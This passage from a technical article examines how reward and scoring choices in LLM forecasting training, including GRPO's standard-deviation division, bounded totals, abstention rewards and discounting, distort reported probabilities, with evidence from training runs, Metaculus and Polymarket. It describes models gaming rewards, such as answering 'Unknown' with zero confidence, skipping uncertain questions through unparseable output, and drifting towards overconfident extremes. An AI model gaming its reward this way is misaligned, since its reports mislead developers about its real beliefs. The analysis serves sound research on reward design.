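| Plus 2 × Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Plus 0.19 × log | about 1.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Plus log | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The accuracy losses closely match the theory. Adding the full log score reduced the model's accuracy by about two-thirds on easy questions and nine-tenths on hard ones, where good answers were less likely and giving up was more rewarding. Late in training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

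Results varied between question sets, though. Both the full log score and the doubled Brier score reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but the doubled Brier score barely reduced it on an easier mathematics set. A scheme can also reduce accuracy without being gameable. Accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems was only 33% under the scheme with unlimited penalties for confident mistakes, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded.

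The fourth row of the table suggests a way to keep the log score. If the program clips confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203, a right answer at the lower limit scores ln 202, or about 5.3, less than a wrong one. Dividing the log score by 5.3, which gives the weight of 0.19, makes a one-point bonus just large enough to offset that difference and prevents the exploit. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the divisor would be about 6.9. Clipping does hide small differences in confidence at the extremes.

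A model that forecasts a fixed yes-or-no question can't use this trick, because it doesn't choose the event. The trick becomes possible again with open-ended questions, such as who will lead a country after its next election. OpenForecaster, the model mentioned in the first section, answers such questions. Ye and colleagues reproduced its reward for comparison, and the formula they give amounts to two points for a correct answer plus the Brier score. An honest model's expected reward is then *p* + *p*², which always rises with the chance that its guess is right. This protection matters most for open-ended questions about the distant future. The best guess at who will lead a country in ten years might have a 10% chance of being right, far below the 65% above which a good-faith answer has a higher expected reward than the trick under correctness plus the log score.

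### Paying for no answer

A training program also has to assign some reward to a response it can't parse, such as one that contains no probability. This lets a model opt out of forecasting, even if the developer didn't intend it. Opting out gives the model a higher expected reward whenever the expected score of its honest report is below the reward for an unparseable response.

Suppose the developer uses the Brier score and gives unreadable responses a fixed −0.1. In the ten-year example, the honest report of 30% has an expected score of −0.21, so the model scores better by writing something unreadable. The same event has only a 3% chance in the first year, and reporting 3% scores about −0.03 on average, so the model answers. It would skip every question where its belief is between about 11% and 89%. Its average score on the questions it answered would look excellent, but the record would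 leave out the questions it was most unsure about.

If invalid responses earn zero by default, a model could get a perfect log or Brier score by never answering, because no forecast can score above zero under those rules. Under the spherical score, zero is the lowest possible reward, so it is a reasonable penalty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* therefore sets the reward for invalid responses separately for each rule: −8 for log, −1 for Brier and the two beta scores, and 0 for spherical. None of these is higher than the reward for the worst valid forecast.

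A milder penalty would be enough for an honest forecaster. It never expects less than −0.25 under the Brier score, so it would do better to answer than to take −0.3 for not answering. But a model early in training may say 90% about events that happen half the time, which earns −0.41 on average. It could learn to stop answering before its forecasts improved. Ye and colleagues likewise gave unusable forecasts the lowest possible score and added a formatting penalty. At a late checkpoint, only 3 of 3,188 test forecasts from their Brier-trained model were invalid.

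Some developers deliberately let a model say it doesn't know. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". The model's accuracy matched that of RLCR, but when they later asked it for its confidence, the calibration error was 0.31. The reward had trained it only to judge whether its chance of being right was above 50%.

Combining many options to abstain, each with a different penalty for wrong answers, can elicit a forecaster's exact confidence, which a single option can't. Tan and colleagues start from a quiz in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering pays off on average only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. If the quiz is run at every value of *t* between 0 and 1, and a stated confidence of 70% means answering wherever *t* is below 70%, the total reward is a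 proper score. Weighting the quiz at threshold *t* by 2(1 − *t*) makes that total exactly correctness plus the Brier score.

### Limits on the total

Honest reporting can also stop being the best strategy when the developer limits the sum of the scores, even if each question's score is strictly proper. Suppose a program adds up the Brier scores in an episode but stops counting losses at −1, so that one bad run can't dominate an update. A forecaster has a total of −0.9 and one question left, about the ten-year event, which it believes has a 30% chance. It can lose at most another 0.1 on that question.

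Suppose a forecaster is penalized by squared error, its total losses are limited to 1, and it has already lost 0.9. It believes an event has a 30% chance of happening. If it honestly reports 30%, it loses 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.1, instead of the usual 0.49, if it does, for an expected loss of 0.093. If it reports 0%, it loses nothing in the first case and 0.1 in the second, for an expected loss of 0.03, so 0% is the best report. A limit on total losses gives a forecaster close to the limit a reason to gamble, because it removes most of the penalty for a bad miss. After the forecaster reaches the limit, all reports score the same.

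An upper limit has the opposite effect. Suppose each question earns 1 minus the squared error, the total can't exceed 10, and the forecaster has 9.4, so only 0.6 more can count. An honest report of 30% would earn 0.51 if the event happens and 0.91 if it doesn't, though only 0.6 of the 0.91 would count. Any report between about 37% and 63%, such as 40%, earns at least 0.6 either way, so the forecaster moves towards the middle of the scale, much as someone who dislikes risk would.

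Late resolution spreads these distortions over more forecasts. A forecaster with many open questions doesn't know how close it is to the limit, so it has to allow for being close. With the lower limit of −1, if earlier questions have a 50% chance of leaving the forecaster at −0.9 and a 50% chance of leaving it nowhere near the limit, its best report for the 30% event is about 18%. To a developer, that would look like an ordinary error of judgment. Limiting the score on each question rather than the sum avoids the problem.

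## Why weighting outcomes unequally shifts the best report

Some forecasting errors matter more than others. A government that wants warning of wars would probably mind a 5% forecast before a war more than a 50% forecast before a peaceful year. A developer might therefore double a forecast's score whenever the event happens, but this changes which report gets the best expected score.

### The tilted report

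Suppose the developer multiplies a strictly proper score *S*(*p*, *y*) by a positive weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the outcome. For a forecaster who gives each outcome *y* a probability of *q*(*y*), the expected reward is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,w(y)\,S(p,y) = Z\sum_y \tilde q(y)\,S(p,y), \qquad \tilde q(y) = \frac{q(y)\,w(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y q(y)\,w(y).$$

The tilted probabilities *q̃* add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a positive constant times the ordinary expected score of a forecaster who believes *q̃*. Under a strictly proper rule, that forecaster does best by reporting *q̃*. The best report under the weights is therefore the tilted report *q̃*, which differs from the forecaster's actual belief whenever the weights differ between outcomes that the forecaster considers possible.

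For a yes-or-no question, the arithmetic is easier in odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. The odds of the tilted report are the odds of the belief times *w*(1)/*w*(0). A belief of 30% has odds of 3 to 7. If a yes counts double, the odds become 6 to 7, so the best report is 46%. Under the Brier score with these weights, the average score is −0.357 for the honest report of 30% and −0.323 for a report of 46%.

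| Belief | Best report if yes counts half | If yes counts double | If yes counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 46.2% | 81.1% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 94.7% | 98.9% |

Switching from the Brier score to the log score doesn't help, because the tilted report is the same under every strictly proper rule. But a developer who knows the weights can recover the belief from the report. If a yes counts double and the forecaster reports 46%, halving the odds gives the 30% belief. This fails when one of the weights is zero. If a score counts only when the event happens, or if every question that resolves no is discarded, the best report is 100% for any belief above zero, and the developer learns nothing from it.

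Weights can also vary from case to case. The best report shifts if the average weight given a yes differs from the average weight given a no, even if nobody chose the weights. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that forecasters who prefer early payments apply such weights themselves, because some outcomes resolve sooner than others.

They credit the result for yes-or-no questions to a lemma that the statistician Dennis Lindley published in 1982. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, dealt with forecasts of continuous quantities such as inflation. Economists had started to compare these forecasts by multiplying the log score by a weight, such as one that emphasized extreme values. Gneiting and Ranjan showed that a forecaster compared this way could do better by misreporting.

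### Weighting whole questions

Giving every outcome the same weight, however small, doesn't change the best report, as noted earlier, but a small weight weakens the incentive to give it. If a question counts a hundredth as much as usual, whatever the answer, a report 20 percentage points off lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0004 instead of 0.04. This may matter in training, because updates from other questions, or from other parts of the reward such as formatting penalties, can outweigh such a small incentive.

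A developer who cares most about wars can therefore count every question about war double, including those that resolve no. Accuracy on war questions then counts for more, but exaggerating the probability of war doesn't raise the model's expected score. The developer must set the weights before knowing the answers. A war that happened usually looks more important than one that didn't, so giving extra weight to questions that turned out to be important would again reward the model for exaggerating.

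### The forecaster's dilemma

The public often weights outcomes unequally without meaning to. In 2009 an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila killed 309 people. Six scientists and a government official went on trial for failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court sentenced each of them to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a two-year sentence for the official.

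*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case and the fame of the economists who predicted the 2008 financial crisis to illustrate a general problem. If people look at forecasts only after a disaster, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Suppose a seismologist believes there is a 1% chance of a major earthquake in the coming month. If an earthquake would bring a hundred times as much scrutiny as a quiet month, the best report is about 50%. If quiet months bring no scrutiny, the best report is 100%.

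Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster could predict and a random part with twice the variance. Three forecasters each gave a probability distribution for every outcome. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, while the unconditional forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but shifted every forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

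| Forecaster | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −1.22 | −2.30 |
| Unconditional | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 |

The extremist scores best of the three on the extreme outcomes, although it is by far the worst overall. Another exaggeration would do even better. If only outcomes above a cutoff count, the best report is the true distribution with everything below the cutoff removed and the rest scaled up to total 100%. The extremist's advantage also depended on how unpredictable the outcomes were. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part large enough, the perfect forecaster scored best on the highest 5% too, because a shift of 2.5 was then far too big.

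Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by sorting cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For example, they can fairly judge an honest forecaster by how often earthquakes followed forecasts above 10%, but not by what the forecasts were before earthquakes.

The evaluator can also put the weight on thresholds. For each level above the cutoff, the evaluator treats "will the value exceed this level?" as a separate question and gives the forecast a Brier score on it, whether or not the outcome was extreme. scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules* describes an equivalent method, in which the evaluator transforms the forecast and the outcome in the same way and then scores them as usual. For a simple cutoff, the transformation replaces every value below the cutoff with the cutoff itself. Under this rule the perfect forecaster scored −0.018, the unconditional forecaster −0.019 and the extremist −0.575.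 The beta scores described earlier do something similar for yes-or-no questions.

Giving extreme outcomes extra weight may be unnecessary. In one set of simulations, Lerch and colleagues compared how often different scores showed that a correct forecast was better than an incorrect one. At the most extreme cutoffs, the unweighted log score did so much more often than the proper weighted scores, because it also used the information in ordinary outcomes.

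### A hidden weight in GRPO

A training algorithm can weight outcomes unequally even if the reward doesn't. The original form of GRPO does this when it divides each answer's relative score by the standard deviation of the group's scores to get the advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update. All the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome. Their scores may be more spread out after a no than after a yes, and the division would then shrink updates more after a no.

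In the earlier group of four reports, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the log scores have a standard deviation of 0.175 if the answer is yes and 0.343 if it is no. Dividing by these standard deviations gives a yes almost twice the weight of a no. When 70% of such questions resolve yes, the tilted report is 82%. The weighting also changes the average advantages.

| Report | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
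| Average advantage without the division | −0.049 | +0.011 | +0.033 | +0.005 |
| Average advantage with the division | −0.63 | −0.09 | +0.27 | +0.45 |

Without the division the update favours 70%, the honest report. With it the update favours 80%.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived the general formulas. Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ be the model's average scores after a yes and after a no, and let *G* now be the number of answers in a group. Without the division, a report *p* has an expected advantage of

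$$\frac{G-1}{G}\Big[q\,\big(S(p,1)-\mu_1\big) + (1-q)\big(S(p,0)-\mu_0\big)\Big].$$

The bracket is the amount by which the report beats the model's average report in expectation. The factor in front arises because each answer's own score is part of the group average, and it is the same for every report, so it does no harm. With the division, the expected advantage in a large group is approximately

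$$\frac{q}{\sigma_1+\varepsilon}\,\big(S(p,1)-\mu_1\big) + \frac{1-q}{\sigma_0+\varepsilon}\,\big(S(p,0)-\mu_0\big),$$

where *σ*₁ and *σ*₀ are the typical standard deviations after a yes and after a no, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The outcome weights are 1/(*σ*₁ + *ε*) and 1/(*σ*₀ + *ε*).

These weights change as the model learns. Suppose all the reports in a group lie close to some value *p*. Under any smooth strictly proper rule, a small change in the report alters the yes score in proportion to 1 − *p* and the no score in proportion to *p*. The standard deviations of the yes and no scores are therefore in the ratio 1 − *p* to *p*, and the weights are in the inverse ratio, *p* to 1 − *p*. A group of reports around 80% gives a yes four times the weight of a no, which tilts the report for a belief of 70% to about 90%. Once the group's reports reach 90%, the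 tilted report for the same belief is above 95%.

The division turns the proper rule into the linear score, which rewards exaggeration. When a group's reports are close together, an answer's advantage depends only on how many standard deviations its report lies above the group's average after a yes, or below it after a no. The average push on the reports therefore has the same sign as 2*q* − 1, the slope of the linear score. Reports drift towards 100% when the belief is above 50% and towards 0% when it is below.

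Bereket and Leskovec worked mainly with the log score. They found a similar pattern for the Brier score and suspected it would hold for other strictly proper rules. The calculation above supports their suspicion as long as the reports are close together and *ε* is negligible.

The division doesn't cause this trouble in mathematics, where developers have used GRPO widely. Each problem has only one right answer, so the division can't weight different outcomes of the same question unequally. It still changes how much each problem counts relative to others, but that doesn't make a wrong answer the best one.

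### What the division does to trained models

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own randomly chosen rate of yes answers. They used a minimal model that could report any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. With the division, the model ended up reporting 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category with a rate above 50%.

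They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on results from a real experiment. Biologists had used the gene-editing technique CRISPR to turn down individual genes in human cells and measured how the activity of other genes changed. The model had to give the probability that turning down a particular gene would have a strong effect on a particular pattern of activity. Half of the examples showed strong effects. The test used genes that the model hadn't seen in training.

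The table also includes PPO and RLOO, two related algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, artificial data | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
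| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

The drift to the extremes would produce almost exactly the figure of 0.239. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, those above 50% average 75%, so a model that reports 99% for all of them is off by 24 percentage points on average. Accuracy here only measures whether a report is on the right side of 50%, so it barely changed, and a developer who tracked it alone wouldn't have noticed the problem.

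The CRISPR comparison is somewhat harsh on the division. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated three of the models where they did best on validation data, which was the same late stage of training for all three. They evaluated the fourth model at that stage too, because they wanted to know where the training led. Its validation reward had started to fall much earlier, so a developer who stopped training when the reward began to fall would have had a better model.

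Reusing sampled answers is another possible source of bias. Training programs often save computation by making several updates from one batch of answers, so the later updates use answers from a slightly older version of the model. A clipping rule limits how much these updates can change the probability of each answer. Bereket and Leskovec compared one update per batch with ten on the artificial data, under both normal and very strict clipping, and found that reusing the answers introduced no noticeable bias. The calibration error never exceeded 0.008 for the three algorithms without the division and stayed at 0.239 for GRPO with it.

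These results fit the finding mentioned earlier that a forecasting model trained with the division gave far more extreme probabilities than one trained without it. Levy's models settled on 50% instead, so the division probably wasn't their only problem.

### More than two outcomes

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with any number of possible answers. They proved that, in a large group, the division moves the target of the update from *q*(*k*) for each answer *k* to

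$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k+\varepsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j+\varepsilon)},$$

where *σ*ₖ is the standard deviation of the scores that the model's reports would get if *k* were the outcome. The target equals the honest report only if all these standard deviations are the same. The proof holds the model's evidence fixed, whereas in real training the model may find different articles in each attempt. It also describes a single update, because the standard deviations change as the model does.

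With more than two answers, unequal weighting does not always produce overconfidence. It always sharpens the forecast if the likelier answers have smaller standard deviations, but otherwise it can flatten the forecast or move probability from one answer to another. Suppose a model believes that three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Its sampled reports vary by about five percentage points for each of the first two and by only half a point for the third. Under the log score, the standard deviations are then about 0.10, 0.17 and 0.025, so the third candidate gets by far the most weight. The update pushes the model towards 34%, 12% and 54%, making the least likely candidate the favourite only because the reports for that candidate varied least.

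Ye and colleagues tested the division in four training runs with GLM-4.5-Air, an open language model with 106 billion parameters. Two runs used the Brier score as the reward and two used the floored log score. In each pair, only one run divided by the standard deviation. The table shows results on 3,188 test forecasts after 39 training steps. The Brier score here is the negative sum of the squared errors over all possible answers, so it runs from −2 to 0.

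| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | −0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | −0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | −0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | −0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Under both rewards, the model trained with the division did worse on both scores. In the first pair, invalid forecasts explain part of the difference, because each one received the worst possible score. Leaving them out shrinks the gap in Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.04. Leaving them out of the second pair, the log runs, makes almost no difference, so those runs are the clearer evidence. The log-trained model with the division also did worse than GLM-4.5-Air before any training, which scored −0.731. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair, the model trained without the division still had significantly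 better scores.

Within each pair, the models did not differ significantly in how often their top answer was right. The division mostly harmed calibration. The models trained with it were too confident, so in practice the distortion took the familiar form, though the theory allows others.

A developer can't repair this by building offsetting weights into the reward. If the developer doubles all the scores for a yes, the standard deviation after a yes doubles too, so dividing by it cancels the change almost exactly. Dividing every group by the same fixed number would be harmless because it weights all outcomes equally, but leaving the division out is simpler.

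## Discounting when the resolution date is uncertain

Most people would rather have $100 today than in ten years. Economists call this discounting and often describe it with a yearly factor. At a factor of 0.9, a payment due in one year is worth 90% as much as one made now, and a payment due in ten years is worth about 35% as much. Discounting doesn't affect the best report if the score arrives on the same day whatever the answer. But if a yes tends to arrive sooner than a no, a forecaster who discounts gives yes more weight, and the best report is a higher probability of yes than the forecaster believes.

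### The ten-year question with discounting

In a fixed-date version of the ten-year example, a developer asks whether the event will have happened by the end of year ten and gives the score only then, even if the event happened in year two. Discounting reduces every possible score to 35% of its value, so the honest report of 30% still has the highest expected score.

Now suppose the developer pays at the end of the year in which the question resolves. A yes in year one has a weight of 0.9, a yes in year two has a weight of 0.81, and so on. A no always waits until the end of year ten. Since the event is equally likely in each year, the weights are

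$$\bar w(1) = \frac{0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{10}}{10} = 0.586, \qquad w(0) = 0.9^{10} = 0.349.$$

A yes therefore counts 1.68 times as much as a no on average. Multiplying the odds of the 30% belief by 1.68 gives odds of 0.72, so the best report is about 42%. The table gives the best report for the same belief under other discount factors.

| Yearly discount factor | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
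|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 30% | 31% | 35% | 42% | 59% | 98% |

Discounting has the same effect whether the scores are rewards or penalties. A forecaster who loses points for errors would rather lose them later, and so guards most against the loss that could come soonest, which is the loss from giving a low probability to an event that happens early.

The incentive to overreport shrinks as the deadline approaches. If the event hasn't happened after five years, the honest report is 17.6% and the optimal report is 21%. At the start of year ten, yes and no would both resolve at the end of that year, so the honest report, about 4%, is optimal again. Someone following these forecasts would see them fall from 42% to 4%, while the forecaster's belief fell only from 30% to 4%.

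The bias reverses if the question can resolve early only as a no. Suppose the question is whether a company will survive for ten years, and it has a 3% chance of failing in each year. The forecaster believes survival is 70% likely, but the best report is 58% because every early resolution is a no. The forecaster's reports on a question and its opposite still add up to 100%, so checking the sum would not reveal the bias.

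Some questions can resolve early with either answer. Hoga and Lehmann give the example of whether a particular person will succeed a company's chief executive. The company could appoint either that person or someone else next month. The direction of the tilt then depends on which answer tends to come sooner, and there is no tilt if the average weights for the two answers are equal.

Their main example is a best-of-three series in which Alice leads Bob by one game to none. A forecaster states the probability, *q*, that Alice will win the series. Alice could win it in game two, but Bob can't win before game three. If the forecaster values a payment after game two at 1 + *r* times the same payment after game three, the best report is

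$$p = \frac{q + r\,P_2}{1 + r\,P_2},$$

where *P*₂ is the probability that Alice wins the series in game two. If each game is a coin toss, *q* is 75% and *P*₂ is 50%. With *r* at 0.1, the best report is 76.2%, and with *r* at 1 it is 83.3%. If either *r* or *P*₂ is zero, the formula gives back the honest report.

### Forecasting when the event will happen

Some questions ask for a date instead of a yes or no. The forecaster then gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date *t*. A common score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score to the probability for each date and adds up the results.

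Let *F*(*t*) be the forecaster's actual belief and *T* the time of the event, with *T* set to the final date *τ* if the event hasn't happened before then. Hoga and Lehmann prove that if the score arrives at time *T* and the forecaster discounts at a continuous rate *r*, the best report is

$$G(t) = F(t)\,\frac{E[e^{-rT}\mid T\le t]}{E[e^{-rT}]}.$$

The fraction compares the average weight of outcomes up to date *t* with the average weight of all outcomes. Earlier outcomes have larger weights, so the fraction is never below 1. The best report therefore gives a probability that the event has happened by any given date that is at least as high as the forecaster believes, and usually higher. The reported probability that the event happens before the final date rises in the same way. The result requires only that later payments are never worth more than earlier ones, so the discount rate doesn't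 have to be constant.

If the event is equally likely at any moment up to *τ*, the formula becomes

$$G(t) = \frac{1-e^{-rt}}{1-e^{-r\tau}}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 a year over ten years, the best report puts a 63% chance on the event happening in the first five years, instead of 50%. The median date moves from the end of year five to about three years and nine months. As the discount factor approaches zero, the best report puts all the probability on the earliest time the event could happen, however unlikely that time is.

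The original ten-year example is similar. Suppose the forecaster must divide 100% among the ten years and "not at all" under a strictly proper rule. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the best report gives 6.4% to year one, more than twice the actual 3%, and 2.5% to year ten. This forecast would mislead someone planning for the coming year more than someone who only wanted the ten-year total.

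### What forecasters on Metaculus did

These results follow from the assumption that forecasters maximize a discounted score. Hoga and Lehmann studied Metaculus to find out whether real forecasters behave this way. Soon after a question resolves, Metaculus forecasters receive points that depend on the log score.

Hoga and Lehmann classified by hand 2,005 yes-or-no questions from the platform's start in 2015 to August 2024. Of these, 775 were fixed-date questions, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 were open-date questions about events that could happen early but couldn't be ruled out early, such as whether Ukraine would sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. A further 197 could resolve early only as no, and 235 were ambiguous. The study excluded questions whose deadlines had not passed by August 2024, because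 it would have counted only the ones that resolved early.

The study compared calibration because nobody can observe a forecaster's belief directly. Events that forecasters gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% on open-date ones.

This difference could have come from the topics. Elections accounted for 25% of the forecasts on fixed-date questions and 3% of those on open-date questions, and people may be better at forecasting elections. Different people may also have chosen different kinds of question. Hoga and Lehmann therefore gave more weight to forecasts on topics under-represented in each group, and compared each person's open-date forecasts with their own fixed-date forecasts. They included 202 people, each of whom had made at least 80 forecasts across at least 40 questions of each kind.

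Straight lines fitted to each person's forecasts relate the stated probabilities to how often the events happened. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 would mean perfect calibration. The average slope was 1.07 for fixed-date questions and, after adjusting for topic, 0.129 lower for open-date questions (standard error 0.012). Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.131, so topics seem to explain little of it.

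The table gives the average reports that the fitted lines imply for events with the same actual frequency.

| Actual frequency | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average report, fixed-date | 14.1% | 32.9% | 51.6% | 70.4% |
| Average report, open-date | 15.1% | 36.4% | 57.7% | 79.1% |

The open-date line implies an average report of 100.4% at a frequency of 90%, which is impossible, so a straight line describes the highest forecasts poorly. Miscalibration worsened the forecasters' Brier scores by about 0.011 on open-date questions and 0.002 on fixed-date ones.

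### Impatience or misjudgement

The same gap would appear if people honestly overestimated how often wars start or companies launch products on time. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they can't use their data to separate impatience from a cognitive bias closely tied to open-date questions. They mainly respond by checking the 197 questions where the event could be ruled out early but not confirmed early, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. If forecasters were trying to score early points, their reports on these questions should be too low. The 28,667 forecasts were lower, on average, than forecasts of equally frequent events on fixed-date questions, though the pattern was less clear than in the main comparison.

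They consider it implausible that a cognitive bias would reverse in this way. The check is evidence against a general habit of saying yes too often. But someone who overestimates how quickly governments fall will give too high a probability to "the government will fall this year" and too low a probability to "the government will survive the year". This bias would reverse with the wording, just as the effect of impatience does. Also, most of the 197 questions were about sports competitions, so they provide little evidence about politics or technology.

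The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. To move a report from 32.9% to 36.4%, a yes has to count about 1.17 times as much as a no. The median forecast horizon in the data was 118 days. If the event is equally likely at any time in that period, points would have to lose about 60% of their value per year to produce a weight of 1.17, and more than 90% to produce the gap at a frequency of 70%. With the mean horizon of 227 days, the required losses are about 40% and 75% per year. This is a rough calculation, and Hoga and Lehmann didn't estimate a discount rate. People may well be that impatient about points on a website, but such steep rates suggest that misjudgement accounts for part of the gap.

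If impatience causes the gap, it should also be larger for forecasts made further ahead. The difference in slope was 0.124 when Hoga and Lehmann kept only each person's first forecast on a question, and 0.115 when they kept only the last. The first figure is larger, as expected, but by less than either figure's standard error. They didn't sort questions by how long they took to resolve, because the quick group would contain more events that had happened surprisingly early, and even honest forecasts would look miscalibrated.

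Averaging a forecaster's scores over the years in which a question was open can produce a similar tilt without any impatience. In the ten-year example, the first year's report would make up the whole average if the event happened that year, but only a tenth of it if the event never happened. The best first-year report would be about 56%. Metaculus avoids this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) announced a change that fixed "a concern with how early resolutions are treated", so averaging probably affected only the earliest forecasts in the study, if any. Scoring the remaining time as zero doesn't help with impatience, since the points still arrive at resolution.

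The statistical evidence is also somewhat weaker than the standard error suggests. The 202 people forecast many of the same questions, so if unusually few of the open-date events happened, most of their records would look worse at once. The checks using only first or last forecasts account for repeated forecasts by one person, but not for this overlap between people.

Hoga and Lehmann think their study probably understates how much impatience can distort forecasts, because many people dislike lying, some forecasters may not know how the scoring works, and most questions in the data were short. These reasons may be right, but they don't show that impatience caused the gap the study measured. A better test would give people the same open-date questions and randomly assign them to be paid either when the question resolves or at the deadline. If misjudgement alone explained the gap, the two groups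 would make the same forecasts.

### Discounts in prediction markets

Prediction markets provide clearer evidence that people discount payments from forecasts. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people often read its price as a probability. But a trader has to pay now and wait for the dollar. For months in 2025, a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year cost about $0.96. Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people staked about $3.3 million on the question that year. The $0.04 gap need not mean that anyone thought the chance of a return was 4%.

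*Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* describes how prediction market prices can move without news about the event. Before the 2024 US election, some contracts on near-impossible results, such as Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, traded at about 0.3%. Their prices rose to about 1.5% on election day because traders who had bet against those results sold their positions at a discount to raise cash for other bets.

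Gebele and Matthes (2026) estimated the discount across Polymarket in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*. They treated a contract's price as the probability multiplied by a factor that falls as the time until payment increases. To isolate that factor, they looked at contracts that had stayed at or above $0.90 for at least seven days, and assumed that the highest prices at each length of time before settlement were for outcomes traders considered practically certain. The implied return for waiting averaged 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on the estimation method.

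In the raw data, contracts priced above $0.90 won more often than their prices implied, and the gap increased with the time they had left to run. Correcting for the estimated discount removed 48% to 88% of that increase. The 6.9% estimate gave the largest correction, but it is also the most likely to include some real doubt about the outcomes. Gebele and Matthes also excluded markets whose prices later reversed sharply, which makes the remaining contracts more likely to have won and could exaggerate how underpriced they were.

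Polymarket questions with several candidates give more direct evidence that the waiting matters. On these questions, traders can exchange bets against some of the candidates for cash plus a smaller position. With five candidates, someone who has bet against four hopeless ones can exchange those four contracts for $3 and a single contract on the fifth. The trader then has to wait for only $1 of the $4, so the discount per contract should be about a quarter of the usual size. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts on such questions traded closer to $1, and closer still when there were more candidates.

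Unlike the tilt in scoring, though, the market discount moves prices towards the middle whichever answer would arrive first. Contracts for yes and no on the same question together cost about $1, so if the near-certain side falls to $0.96, the other rises to $0.04. Market prices therefore support the assumption that people discount delayed payments from forecasts, but they are not evidence that people exaggerate the chance of early events to get their scores sooner.

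In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tested how AI traders respond to delay. Ten copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, traded contracts on an event with a true probability of 5% or 95%. Each copy saw 200 random draws with that probability, so it could estimate the right price well but not exactly. The event resolved after four days in half of the 400 sessions and after two years in the other half. The copies could also put their money into a safe investment or a riskier one with a higher expected return.

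When the contracts paid no interest, the longer wait raised the average pricing error from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points and reduced the share of wealth held in contracts at the end of trading from 75% to 17%. The gap between prices and the traders' own probability estimates grew by about as much as the gap between prices and the truth, so the traders seem to have known roughly the right probability and chosen not to bet on it. When the contracts paid interest at the safe rate, the effect of the longer wait on pricing error fell by about 83%, and the share of wealth held in contracts with the two-year wait rose to 62%.

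The instructions told the models to maximize their final wealth and listed the returns available elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can account for the cost of waiting when its task includes one, but not whether models are impatient without such instructions. Maresca also notes that the effect was about a tenth of what an economic model of the market predicted, and far below the 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points that an earlier study found in real markets with more than 100 days to run. Real long-range questions are also harder, and some of what looks like discounting in historical prices may be ordinary uncertainty.

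### Four possible remedies

Hoga and Lehmann consider four ways of dealing with the problem, and find drawbacks in all of them.

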